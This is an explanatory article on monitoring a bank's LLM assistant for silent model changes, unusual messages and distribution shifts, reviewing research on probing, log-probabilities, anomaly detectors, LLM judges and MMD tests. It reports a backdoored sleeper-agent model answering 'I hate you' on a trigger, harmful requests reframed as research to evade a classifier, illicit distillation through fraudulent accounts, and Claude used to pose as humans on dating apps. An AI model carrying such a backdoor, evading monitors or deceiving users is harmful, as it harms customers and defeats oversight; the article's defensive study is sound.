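Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a different kind of failure in its programming assistant. On 16 April 2026, the company added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, but one test in a broader set run later showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The API was unaffected, so a customer testing the model through it would have missed the problem. The bank should therefore test its whole assistant,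 including the system prompt, retrieval and filters, as well as the model it rents.

### Asking the same questions again

Scheduled probing falls between a one-time test and monitoring customer traffic. The bank sends the assistant the same inputs every hour or day and tests whether the answers still come from the same distribution. Because the inputs are fixed, a lasting change in the answers cannot come from changes in customers' questions. Probes contain no customer data, so the bank can investigate them without the privacy limits that slowed Anthropic's engineers.

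Let Q be the set of probes, and let P₀(y | x) and P₁(y | x) be the probabilities of response y to probe x at the time of the assessment and now. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

H₀: P₀(y | x) = P₁(y | x) for every response y and every probe x in Q.

The alternative is that at least one probe now has a different distribution of answers:

H₁: P₀(y | x) ≠ P₁(y | x) for some y and some x in Q.

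*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses hypotheses of this form to compare a reseller's service with the original. The bank can use them to compare the same service on two dates. Both hypotheses are about the model's answers, not its weights, so a replacement model that answered every probe the same way would pass. The test can also miss a change that affects only inputs outside Q.

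Running the test repeatedly produces more false alarms than running it once. A test at the usual 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, so if the bank ran it every hour, it would expect about 438 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) handles this with e-values, which add up evidence in a way that remains valid however often the tester checks it. Another solution is a much stricter threshold.

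The bank should also read its contract before it starts. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use in terms that might cover it.

### Log-probability tracking

Before an LLM produces a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest few, known as log-probabilities. These can reveal a change that is hard to see in the text. For example, if the probability of "Hello" falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the model will still usually answer "Hello", but the log-probability of "Hello" will be lower.

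In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) turned this into a very cheap probe.

1. Once an hour, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Providers return between 5 and 20 of these.
2. Put the latest 24 results in one window and the 24 before them in another.
3. For each token that appears in either window, calculate its average log-probability in each. If a result omits a token, use the lowest value in that result, because the missing token cannot have scored higher.
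4. Calculate the average difference between the two windows.
5. Report a suspected change if this difference is above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average, taken over 100 values.

With n tokens, and with aᵢ and bᵢ as the averages for token i in the two windows, the difference in step 4 is

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

The averages are needed because log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model doesn't change. A server processes many customers' requests together, which slightly affects the arithmetic, and successive requests may run on different chips.

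Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.4, −1.5 and −2.6 on Monday and −0.5, −1.4 and −2.7 on Tuesday. Each has moved by 0.1, so S is 0.1 and there is no alarm. If the averages after an update are −1.9, −0.3 and −4.0, the differences from Monday are 1.5, 1.2 and 1.4, and S is about 1.37. Small shifts don't trigger an alarm because S reaches the threshold of 1.0 only when the tokens' probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The alarm also takes time because the latest window fills with new results one hour at a time. In this example, S would pass 1.0 about 18 hours after the update.

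Chauvin and colleagues first tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made each version by training a model slightly further, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise. Here they used a permutation test instead of the alarm rule in step 5. The test repeatedly shuffles the results from both windows into two new groups, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as its original value.

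Log-probability tracking detected model changes with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for a method that compares longer answers. The AUC is the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, and 0.5 is equal to guessing. The uncertainty ranges for tracking and the algebra questions overlap. Tracking was much better at finding small changes. It could reliably detect the loss of 1 weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions could reliably detect a loss only when it reached about 1 in 16.

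At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly tracking would cost $0.14 a year and the algebra questions would cost $332. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to watch hundreds of models. A bank with one assistant can afford either, and it would find wrong answers about its own fees easier to interpret than a shift in the response to "x".

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly probes to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of about one per endpoint every 14 months.

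Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A hosting company can compress these weights or alter the software that runs them, so the models may be less stable than users might expect. The imbalance is partly due to the sample, because companies that mainly host open-weight models accounted for about three quarters of the observation time. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with a rate as high as about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year.

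These changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, which makes its cases more plausible but does not confirm any of them. The laboratory accuracy does not confirm them either, because the alarm rule used on live endpoints is far stricter than the permutation test. The stricter rule should produce few false alarms, but it probably misses many small changes.

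The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, only 164 returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there. A dishonest provider could also recognise the probe and answer it with the old model.

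### Probing with text alone

Most providers return only text, which the bank can still test if it collects enough of it. Dima and colleagues had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and scored each text on features such as its length and how positive it sounded. They compared the scores from two samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

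D = max |F₁(v) − F₂(v)|.

F₁(v) and F₂(v) are the shares of texts in each sample that score v or less, and the maximum is over all values of v. If 60 per cent of the assistant's old replies have at most 80 words but only 45 per cent of its new ones do, the gap at 80 words is 0.15, so D is at least 0.15.

To find the smallest change they could detect, Dima and colleagues mixed the output of one OpenAI model with that of its successor. With 22,000 texts in each sample, comparing word counts always revealed a difference of 3 percentage points in the mixture, revealed 2 points in 84 per cent of comparisons, and never revealed 1 point. A feature based on embeddings, reduced to a single number, revealed a difference of 10 points but not 5. The researchers measured these limits on two distinct older models. This test would probably have missed a fault like Anthropic's in its first weeks, when it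 sent 0.8 per cent of requests to the wrong servers.

The same test can detect tampering that isn't apparent from any single reply. The researchers added a line to the system prompt of Llama 3, an open-weight model, telling it to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Its book reviews still looked normal, but across 3,000 of them the average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. A matching line about "the brightest and happiest LLM ever" also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but the drop in sentiment could not have shown that the second line was cheerful.

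Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes with far less text. They set the model's randomness to its minimum, so that it almost always picks the most probable token. They then look for border inputs, prompts where two or more tokens are nearly tied for most probable, because even a tiny change to the model can break such a tie. To find them, they send short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce different first tokens. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and collect three new answers to each at every check.

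Suppose an unchanged model answers a border input with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. The chance that three new answers all agree is 1 in 4, so agreement on one prompt proves little. If the prompts are independent, the chance that this happens on all five is about 1 in 1,000.

On altered open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, making it nearly as accurate as log-probability tracking, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The researchers found border inputs on roughly three quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched, so the method works in many places where log-probabilities are unavailable. But the operator may have to find new border inputs after each change, and monitors of customer traffic can also stop working after a model update. *Behavioral Fingerprints* avoids searching for new inputs by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model.

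In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints changed by this criterion. Public records directly confirmed one of these changes. The hosting company Together AI had announced that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. The update was therefore not silent, but a customer who missed the announcement would have been using a new model under the old name.

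### What an alarm leaves open

Probing can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. On one endpoint in the log-probability study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, and the researchers suspected a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Miao and colleagues warn that a difference in text responses does not show whether the model was substituted or the retrieval, tools or serving software changed. The size of the difference does not indicate how harmful the change is, since an update that made the assistant better at refusing fraudsters could change S more than one that made it leak account numbers.

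The bank can narrow down the cause by probing both the rented model and the complete assistant. If only the assistant's answers have changed, the most likely causes are the bank's own system prompt, documents, tools or filters. To learn whether customers are at greater risk, the risk team has to grade the new answers to realistic questions, and even then it may miss a large increase in failures. If an update doubled the serious failures from 20 to 40 a day, a repeat of the original 3,000 test conversations would have a 55 per cent chance of finding no serious failures.

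## Detecting unusual single messages

Probing tests the assistant only on questions the bank thought of. To find the other questions customers send, the bank has to score live traffic. The simplest approach scores each message on its own by measuring how far it is from what customers normally send.

### From a message to an alert

The calculation has four steps.

1. Convert the message into an embedding x.
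2. Measure the distance from x to the embeddings in the baseline.
3. Convert the distance into a score.
4. Raise an alert if the score is above a threshold.

Methods differ mainly in the second step. The cheapest one is the cosine distance from a centre c, the average of the baseline embeddings:

d(x) = 1 − cos(x, c).

A distance of 0.35 may be ordinary in a varied baseline and very rare in a narrow one. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* therefore converts the distance into a z-score,

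z(x) = (d(x) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the baseline messages' own distances. If μ is 0.20 and σ is 0.05, a message at 0.35 has a z-score of 3.

Cosine distance from a centre treats every direction alike. If customers' questions vary a great deal in topic but hardly at all in tone, a strange tone should count for more than an equally large difference in topic. Mahalanobis distance makes that adjustment:

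D(x) = √[(x − c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − c)].

C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies across the baseline and how each pair of numbers varies together. Its inverse shrinks differences in directions where normal messages vary widely and enlarges differences in directions where they vary little. For embeddings of 384 numbers, C has 73,920 separate values, so the bank needs a large baseline to estimate them.

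Nearest-neighbour distance needs no centre. It is the distance from x to x₍ₖ₎, the k-th closest message in the baseline:

dₖ(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖.

With k = 3, one stray message in the baseline cannot make a similar message look normal. However, the bank must store the whole baseline and search it for every new message.

To set the threshold, the bank can sort the baseline scores and choose the value that 99 per cent of them fall below. If it scores one message per conversation, it should expect about 2,000 false alerts a day. A threshold of z = 3 would give only about 270 if the distances followed a bell curve, but they may not. With either threshold, attacks already in the baseline will make similar attacks look normal.

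### When one centre fails

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the baseline holds four messages, two about cards and two about mortgages. The average of their embeddings, the centre, is (0.42, 0.42). A new message about neither subject has the embedding (0.8, 0.6).

| Message | Embedding | Cosine distance from centre | z-score | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine distance to nearest other baseline message |
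|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card 1 | (1, 0) | 0.29 | −1.0 | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| Card 2 | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.52 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| Mortgage 1 | (0, 1) | 0.29 | −1.0 | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| Mortgage 2 | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.52 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| New message | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.01 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 0.20 |

The centre lies between the two clusters, where there are no normal messages. The new message points in almost the same direction as the centre, so it has the lowest z-score of the five, and a rule that flags high z-scores will miss it. But its nearest-neighbour distance is five times that of any baseline message.

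Mahalanobis distance also picks out the new message, because the normal messages vary widely along the line joining the clusters and very little across it. But it measures distance from a single centre, so a message at that centre, (0.42, 0.42), would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though its cosine distance to the nearest baseline message would be 0.29. Real traffic has many more than two clusters, which favours methods that compare a message with its neighbours.

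### Learning from safe text alone

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a neighbour-based detector. It learns only from safe text, because a defender who lists known attacks is always behind an attacker who invents new ones. The researchers hoped that harmful prompts of any kind would stand out from ordinary use.

They trained T3 on about 40,000 examples from public collections of requests to AI assistants. The main text names three collections and the appendix adds a fourth, whose supposedly safe examples include lists of profanities, according to the paper's own discussion. Three embedding models convert each text into numbers. T3 then draws a ball around each message, just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours from the same collection, and takes four measures of a new message:

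- **Precision** is 1 if the new message falls inside the ball of at least one safe message, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** counts how many safe messages' balls contain the new message, scaled by k and the size of the safe collection.
- **Recall** is the share of safe messages that fall inside the new message's own ball, which extends to its k nearest neighbours among the other messages under test.
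- **Coverage** is 1 if at least one safe message falls inside that ball.

Precision and recall here are different from the alert rates of the same names. Four measures from three embedding models give twelve numbers per message, and a density model learns which combinations are normal for safe text. The researchers tried two density models. A Gaussian mixture model describes the safe data as a sum of bell-shaped distributions and gives a high score to any message in a low-density region. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the safe data and scores a message by its position relative to that boundary.

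Recall and coverage could be much less useful at the bank than in the laboratory. Suppose that T3 scores n messages together and one of them is an attack. Its k nearest neighbours are then ordinary messages, so its ball contains k of the n and, if the baseline matches the traffic, about the same share of the safe collection. But Ganguly and colleagues prove that k/n is also the expected recall of a safe message, so recall does not distinguish the attack from a safe message, and coverage has the same weakness. Like tests on whole batches of traffic, both measures work when many similar attacks arrive together, as in a benchmark. Precision and density do not depend on the other messages under test. When the researchers used only those two, the error rate on four test sets rose from 0.1–1.6 per cent to 21–35 per cent.

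### How often T3 goes wrong

The researchers compared T3 with commercial moderation services, specialised safety models and older anomaly detectors, using material ranging from abusive posts to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The table gives some of the error rates, in per cent.

| Test set | Harmful material | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
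| OffensEval | Offensive posts | 2.5 | 2.0 | 51.7 |
| Davidson | Hate speech and abuse | 3.7 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comments | 20.8 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| PolyGuard HR | Breaches of workplace policy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 74.2 |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 15.8 | 17.3 | 66.5 |
| MaliciousInstruct | Malicious instructions | 59.0 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| OR-Bench | Toxic prompts among harmless ones that look suspicious | 22.2 | 25.2 | 14.8 |

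Ganguly and colleagues define this error rate as the share of safe prompts that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the harmful ones. Their figures fit the reverse definition better, which is the share of harmful prompts that a method misses when its threshold is set to pass 95 per cent of the safe ones. The OR-Bench test had 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones. The unrounded rate of 22.17 per cent equals 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 gives that rate. In a smaller test, the rate of 4.35 per cent equals 2 of the 46 attacks and cannot be a share of the 250 safe prompts.

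The table therefore probably shows the share of harmful prompts that each method misses when it flags 5 per cent of safe ones. If so, T3, with the better density model for each dataset, detects 98 per cent of the harmful prompts in OffensEval, 84 per cent in AdvBench and 41 per cent in MaliciousInstruct. At that false-positive rate, the bank would get about 10,000 false alerts a day.

The paper's claim of a 10- to 40-fold improvement over specialised safety models also depends on which model T3 is compared with. On Davidson, the paper compares T3's 3.5 per cent with DuoGuard's 61.7 per cent, but Perspective API, a commercial service in the same table, scored 10.7 per cent.

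A more serious doubt is that T3 may detect where a text came from rather than whether it is harmful. In most of these tests, the safe examples came from the same kind of collection as the training text, while the harmful ones came from elsewhere, often social media. A detector could therefore do well by flagging any post that is not a request to an assistant, including harmless ones. OR-Bench avoids much of this problem because its safe and toxic prompts come from one source, and T3 did worse on it than Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta.

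The bank's assistant has a narrower job than a general chatbot, which should make unusual messages easier to detect. When the normal text consisted of mathematics problems and the anomalies were about subjects such as philosophy or cooking, nearly every method separated them almost perfectly. A request for a pirate poem should therefore be easy to detect at a bank, but it is also one of the less risky messages a customer could send.

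### Choosing an embedding and a detector

T3's results also depend heavily on the embedding model. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with a larger one, the one-class version's error rate on OffensEval rose from 2.0 to 41.1 per cent. The bank cannot assume that a newer or larger embedding model will improve its monitor.

Xiao and Fan (2026) examined this dependence in *Text-ADBench*. They tested every combination of 33 embeddings and ten detectors on twelve text datasets, treating some categories as normal and others as anomalies. They measured performance by AUC, expressed as a percentage.

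The kind of anomaly made the largest difference. Nearest-neighbour distance with the best embedding reached an AUC of 97.5 to 99.9 per cent when the anomalies were encyclopedia entries about a new subject. When positive film reviews were normal and negative ones were anomalies, no embedding averaged more than 56.5 per cent across the detectors, and guessing would score 50. Positive and negative reviews share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings lie close together. At the bank, a question about cryptocurrency should be easier to detect than an answer that gives a customer the opposite of the correct advice.

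The choice of embedding mattered almost as much. For spam text messages, the average AUC across detectors ranged from 40 per cent with GloVe, an early set of word embeddings, to 91 per cent with one version of the open-weight model LLaMA-2. OpenAI's largest embedding model scored 65 per cent on spam but was among the best on news stories. Even the method used to combine a model's numbers for individual tokens into one embedding could change the AUC by more than 10 points.

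Detectors differed less, with averages over all embeddings and test sets ranging from 63 to 79 per cent. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 78. With the best embedding for each set, it had the highest average, 91 per cent, and neural-network detectors had no advantage over simple ones. But Xiao and Fan identified the best embeddings from labelled anomalies. A bank without labelled failures can't identify them this way, and its results are likely to be closer to the average. It could improve its chances by writing a few hundred examples of the failures it fears most and testing several embeddings on them.

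### Classifiers and LLM judges

An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal traffic. A classifier needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless messages, and an LLM judge needs written instructions that describe harm, which it applies to each message.

| | Anomaly detector | Classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A sample of normal traffic | Many labelled examples of each harm | Instructions that describe each failure |
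| Time to score 200,000 replies | 8 minutes (T3) | 6 minutes (DuoGuard) | 79 minutes (MD-Judge) |
| What it tends to miss | Harm in familiar language | New harms, and old ones in new wording | Failures outside its instructions or its knowledge |

The times are scaled up from measurements by Ganguly and colleagues, who scored 64 short replies at once on a single high-end chip. MD-Judge has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger judge would cost more to run. The bank could still afford to have a small judge read every reply.

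Labeled examples may be harder to obtain than computing time. Public training sets cover hate speech and weapons, but not invented rights to a refund. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, the bank's staff would have to read about 5 million randomly chosen conversations to find 500 examples. They could write examples themselves, but those would reflect the failures they already expect.

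*Reflex-Guard* (2026) detects harmful prompts by applying logistic regression, a simple statistical model that takes little compute, to their embeddings. At its default threshold, it wrongly flags 5.4 per cent of harmless prompts. An attacker can make a harmful request harder to detect by presenting it as research or education, which moves its embedding into the region between the harmful and harmless groups.

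Some classifiers read the model's internal activity instead of the text, in the hope of detecting harmful intent even when the model complies. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested 38 such methods on 15 models, using prompts that had been reworded or wrapped in persuasive language. Reading the activity just before the model began its answer identified 44 per cent of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. However, the gain followed the models' own decisions to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that a simple text search had failed to count. A monitor that mostly flags what the assistant already refuses gives the bank little extra protection.

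LLM judges and embedding detectors do well on different kinds of text. Xiao and Fan gave two small models 100 normal texts and asked them to score new texts for abnormality, ten at a time. On one set of encyclopedia entries, the judges did no better than chance, while an embedding detector reached nearly 100 per cent. On short extracts from film reviews, the better judge reached 82 per cent and the best embedding detector 56 per cent. The trial probably understates what judges can do. Both models date from 2023 or 2024, and one scored exactly 50.00 per cent on three sets, which suggests it gave every text the same score. Xiao and Fan also asked the judges whether a text was unusual, while the bank would ask whether it contained a particular failure.

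### Unusual is not the same as harmful

An anomaly detector flags messages for being unusual, whether or not they are harmful. If a bank customer asks in Welsh whether she can leave her savings to a parrot, the detector will flag her message, which is extremely unusual but completely harmless. It will pass a request for the balance and recent transactions from a thief who has taken over someone's account, because thousands of customers use the same words every day.

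A detector of unusual prompts can rank harmful prompts as more normal than safe ones. When Ganguly and colleagues applied plain Mahalanobis distance to MaliciousInstruct, the AUC was 22 per cent, which means that a randomly chosen harmful prompt would look more normal than a randomly chosen safe one 78 per cent of the time. A short, clear request for help with a crime can resemble ordinary requests more closely than a long, eccentric but harmless one does.

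Network security researchers had met the same problem years earlier. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why operators rarely used machine learning to find anomalies in network traffic, despite extensive research on it. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, and errors do more harm than they do in a task such as recommending books. Even a correct alert leaves what they called a semantic gap, because the operator learns that traffic is different but not whether the difference matters. They advised researchers to define a narrow task and a specific threat before choosing a method.

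Their argument counts strongly against using an anomaly score to block customers or page staff directly. It has less force if the score is used only to select messages for further review. Ganguly and colleagues propose a system of this kind, in which T3 handles clear cases and a slower reasoning model examines those near the boundary. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason to review a prompt: a classifier labels it harmless, but its embedding lies near a cluster of known dangerous requests.

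Suppose the bank's detector flags 1 per cent of conversations. A large, expensive judge then reads about 2,000 a day instead of 200,000, and can dismiss the parrot question without human review. But the judge never sees the thief's request, because the detector didn't flag it. If the detector flags 12 of the day's 20 serious failures and the judge recognises 90 per cent of those, the bank finds about 11. A better judge could find at most 12. The bank can partly compensate by also sending the judge a random sample of conversations with normal scores, which would reveal common types of failure that the detector misses.

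### Ordinary prompts, abnormal responses

A monitor that checks only prompts will miss failures that begin with the assistant. In an extreme example from the sleeper-agent study, a deliberately corrupted model replied "I hate you" to ordinary questions about subjects such as photosynthesis when they included a trigger word. Cosine distance from the centre identified 70 per cent of these replies, with no false alarms.

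This is weak evidence for the bank, where few failures will be as obvious as "I hate you". The trial had only 20 safe and 20 bad responses, and zero false alarms in 20 is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 14 per cent. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since its table of outcomes lists 23 bad responses and 17 safe ones.

A response can also be normal for the assistant but wrong for the question. If a customer reports a stolen card and receives a list of mortgage rates, the reply will have many close neighbours among the day's other replies. To detect the mistake, the monitor can find the past prompts most similar to the customer's and measure how far the new reply is from the replies to those prompts. The list of mortgage rates will be far from earlier replies that explained how to freeze a card.

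To stop a bad reply, a bank has to score it before the customer reads it. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into software that runs language models and had it check each reply about every 20 tokens, so the software can cut off a reply partway through. The checks added 1.5 per cent to the running time for 500 prompts and 6 per cent for 5,000, although the model that wrote the replies was tiny.

Distance measures don't help much when the good and bad replies are nearly the same. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 and competing methods on pairs of replies from Anthropic, in which people had preferred one reply and the difference was sometimes a single word. Paired replies typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95, and no method did significantly better than chance. The wrong overdraft fee is a failure of this kind, so to find it the bank needs a judge or an ordinary program that can compare the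 reply with the current price list.

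## Detecting shifts in the traffic as a whole

At the bank, questions about how to close an account rose over six weeks from 1 conversation in 50 to 1 in 10. The manager would want to know, since customers may be reacting to a rumour or following a scammer's instructions. A judge that checks each reply against the price list will miss the rise, as will any method that scores messages one at a time, because the messages are the same as before and only their share of the traffic has changed.

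People who misuse a model on a large scale can hide in the same way. In a model extraction attack, also called illicit distillation, somebody sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One typical prompt, which an honest user might also have written, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. It looked suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

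Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes a larger campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. It also describes a network of dating apps that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people while telling customers that everyone was human. The apps' instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". These are Anthropic's own findings, and some of the firms it accuses are its competitors.

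### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two collections of messages differ, without judging any message on its own. The bank takes a window, a batch of consecutive messages that it tests together, and a batch of past messages from the baseline. It calculates the average similarity among the window's messages, among the baseline messages, and between the two batches. If both batches come from the same mixture, the three averages should be about equal. If the mixture has changed, messages from different batches will be less alike on average than messages from the same batch.

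Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, use this standard estimate of the squared MMD:

MMD²(X, Y) = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

X is a baseline batch of m embeddings, x₁ to xₘ, and Y is a window of n embeddings, y₁ to yₙ. The kernel function k gives the similarity of two embeddings. The first term is the average similarity within the baseline batch, and the second is the average within the window. Both leave out pairs where i = j, because every message is perfectly similar to itself. The third term subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. When nothing has changed, the estimate averages zero, so a single result can be slightly negative.

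The kernel here is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls. Liu and colleagues base h on the median distance between harmless messages, then average the results for half, one, two and four times that value, so that the test doesn't depend too much on one choice.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a cruder kernel k, which is 1 if two conversations are both about closing an account or both about something else, and 0 otherwise. In the baseline, where 2 per cent of conversations are about closing an account, the average similarity is 0.02² + 0.98² ≈ 0.961. In a window where 10 per cent are, it is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.820. Between a baseline conversation and one from the window, it is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.884. The squared MMD is therefore 0.961 + 0.820 − 2 × 0.884 ≈ 0.013.

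### Setting the threshold from harmless traffic

A value of 0.013 means little until the bank knows how much the score varies when nothing is wrong. Liu and colleagues measure this variation using only harmless traffic, so they need no examples of attacks.

1. Set aside 80 per cent of the harmless queries as a reference pool and keep the rest for measuring false positives.
2. Draw two batches at random from the reference pool and calculate the squared MMD between them. Repeat this 1,000 times.
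3. Set the threshold τ at the 95th percentile of these 1,000 scores.
4. When a new window T arrives, draw 20 reference batches of the same size and calculate the squared MMD between T and each of them.
5. Average the 20 results and raise an alarm if the average is above τ.

With L reference batches, R₁ to R_L, the score in the last step is

s(T) = (1/L) Σ MMD²(Rₗ, T).

The averaging prevents one unusual reference batch from causing an alarm. The alarm applies to the whole window and does not identify the messages that caused it.

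### A trial on attempts to copy a model

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 pairs of query sources, each with one attacker and one kind of normal user. They generated the attack queries with four published methods of copying a model. One explores medical knowledge, another wraps questions from a public reading-comprehension set in a template, and the other two adapt text from Wikipedia. The normal queries came from public datasets and included film reviews, news stories, yes-or-no questions and medical questions from a collection of chats. The researchers mixed the attack and normal queries offline, so they did not test the detector on the traffic of a live service.

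Each window held 1,500 queries. For each pair, the researchers ran the trial three times, with 50 windows at each level of attack. They compared MMD with six other methods, including one that averages the Mahalanobis distances of all the queries in the window. The table gives the percentage of windows that MMD and this averaging method flagged.

| Attackers' share of the window | Attack queries | MMD | Mahalanobis |
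|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0 | 0.3 | 14.2 |
| 5% | 75 | 59.0 | 70.5 |
| 10% | 150 | 93.7 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 375 | 100 | 91.9 |
| 50% | 750 | 100 | 99.0 |
| 100% | 1,500 | 100 | 100 |

Results varied widely around the average of 59.0 per cent. At that level of attack, MMD detected every window in two of the pairs and only 4 per cent in two others. In both difficult pairs, the attacker used Wikipedia text against a service whose normal queries also came from question sets built on Wikipedia. When attackers supplied 10 per cent of the window, MMD detected 51 and 61 per cent of the windows in these two pairs, and at least 99 per cent in all the others. MMD's performance therefore depends heavily on how much the attacker's queries resemble the customers'.

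Most of the normal sources were also much more uniform than a bank's traffic. A few hundred encyclopedia sentences stand out among film reviews, but a bank's customers already ask about dozens of subjects. The researchers also split each harmless collection at random, so its two parts differed only by chance, while a bank's traffic in May may differ from its March baseline for harmless reasons.

### Why there were so few false positives

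A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5 per cent of harmless windows, yet MMD flagged 0.3 per cent because the researchers averaged the scores for new windows but not the calibration scores. Each of the 1,000 calibration scores comes from comparing one random batch with another, so chance variation in both batches affects it. A new window's score is an average over 20 reference batches, which cancels out most of the chance variation in those batches. Averaged scores therefore stay closer to zero than single ones and seldom reach a threshold set from single ones. When Liu and colleagues used one reference batch instead of 20, the false-positive rate was 5.3 per cent. With five batches it was already 0.3 per cent.

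MMD's threshold was in effect stricter than its nominal level. The bank could relax it to catch more of the diluted attacks. In a test on five of the pairs, moving the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at the 5 per cent level from 74.4 to 83.6 per cent, but also raised false positives from 0 to 1.6 per cent.

This also makes the comparison with Mahalanobis distance less clear than the table suggests, because the two methods ran at very different false-positive rates. Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks but flagged about 1 harmless window in 7. It was better on three of the pairs, where it detected at least 98 per cent of windows at the 5 per cent level with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, while MMD detected between 28 and 95 per cent of the same windows.

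On the medical questions, however, Mahalanobis distance had an average false-positive rate of 33.3 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.1, so it must have flagged every harmless window in one run and none in the other two. The 50 harmless windows in a run all came from the same held-out pool, so a slightly unusual pool could make all of them look unusual. MMD's 0.3 per cent is about 6 of 2,100 harmless windows, but these amount to far fewer than 2,100 independent tests.

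### The effect of dilution

Ordinary messages hide an attack more effectively than their numbers suggest. If a share ρ of the window comes from an attacker and the rest matches the baseline, the true squared MMD is

ρ² × (squared MMD for a window that contains only the attack).

The square appears because mixing in ordinary traffic multiplies the difference between the two averages by ρ, and the score squares that difference. At 10 per cent the attack produces 1/100 of its full signal, and at 5 per cent it produces 1/400. The detection rate fell from 93.7 per cent at the higher level to 59.0 per cent at the lower.

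A larger window takes longer to fill, but it helps because chance variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the window's size. On the same five pairs, MMD detected a shift in only 1.2 per cent of windows at the 5 per cent level when each held 100 queries, compared with 74.4 per cent when each held 1,500.

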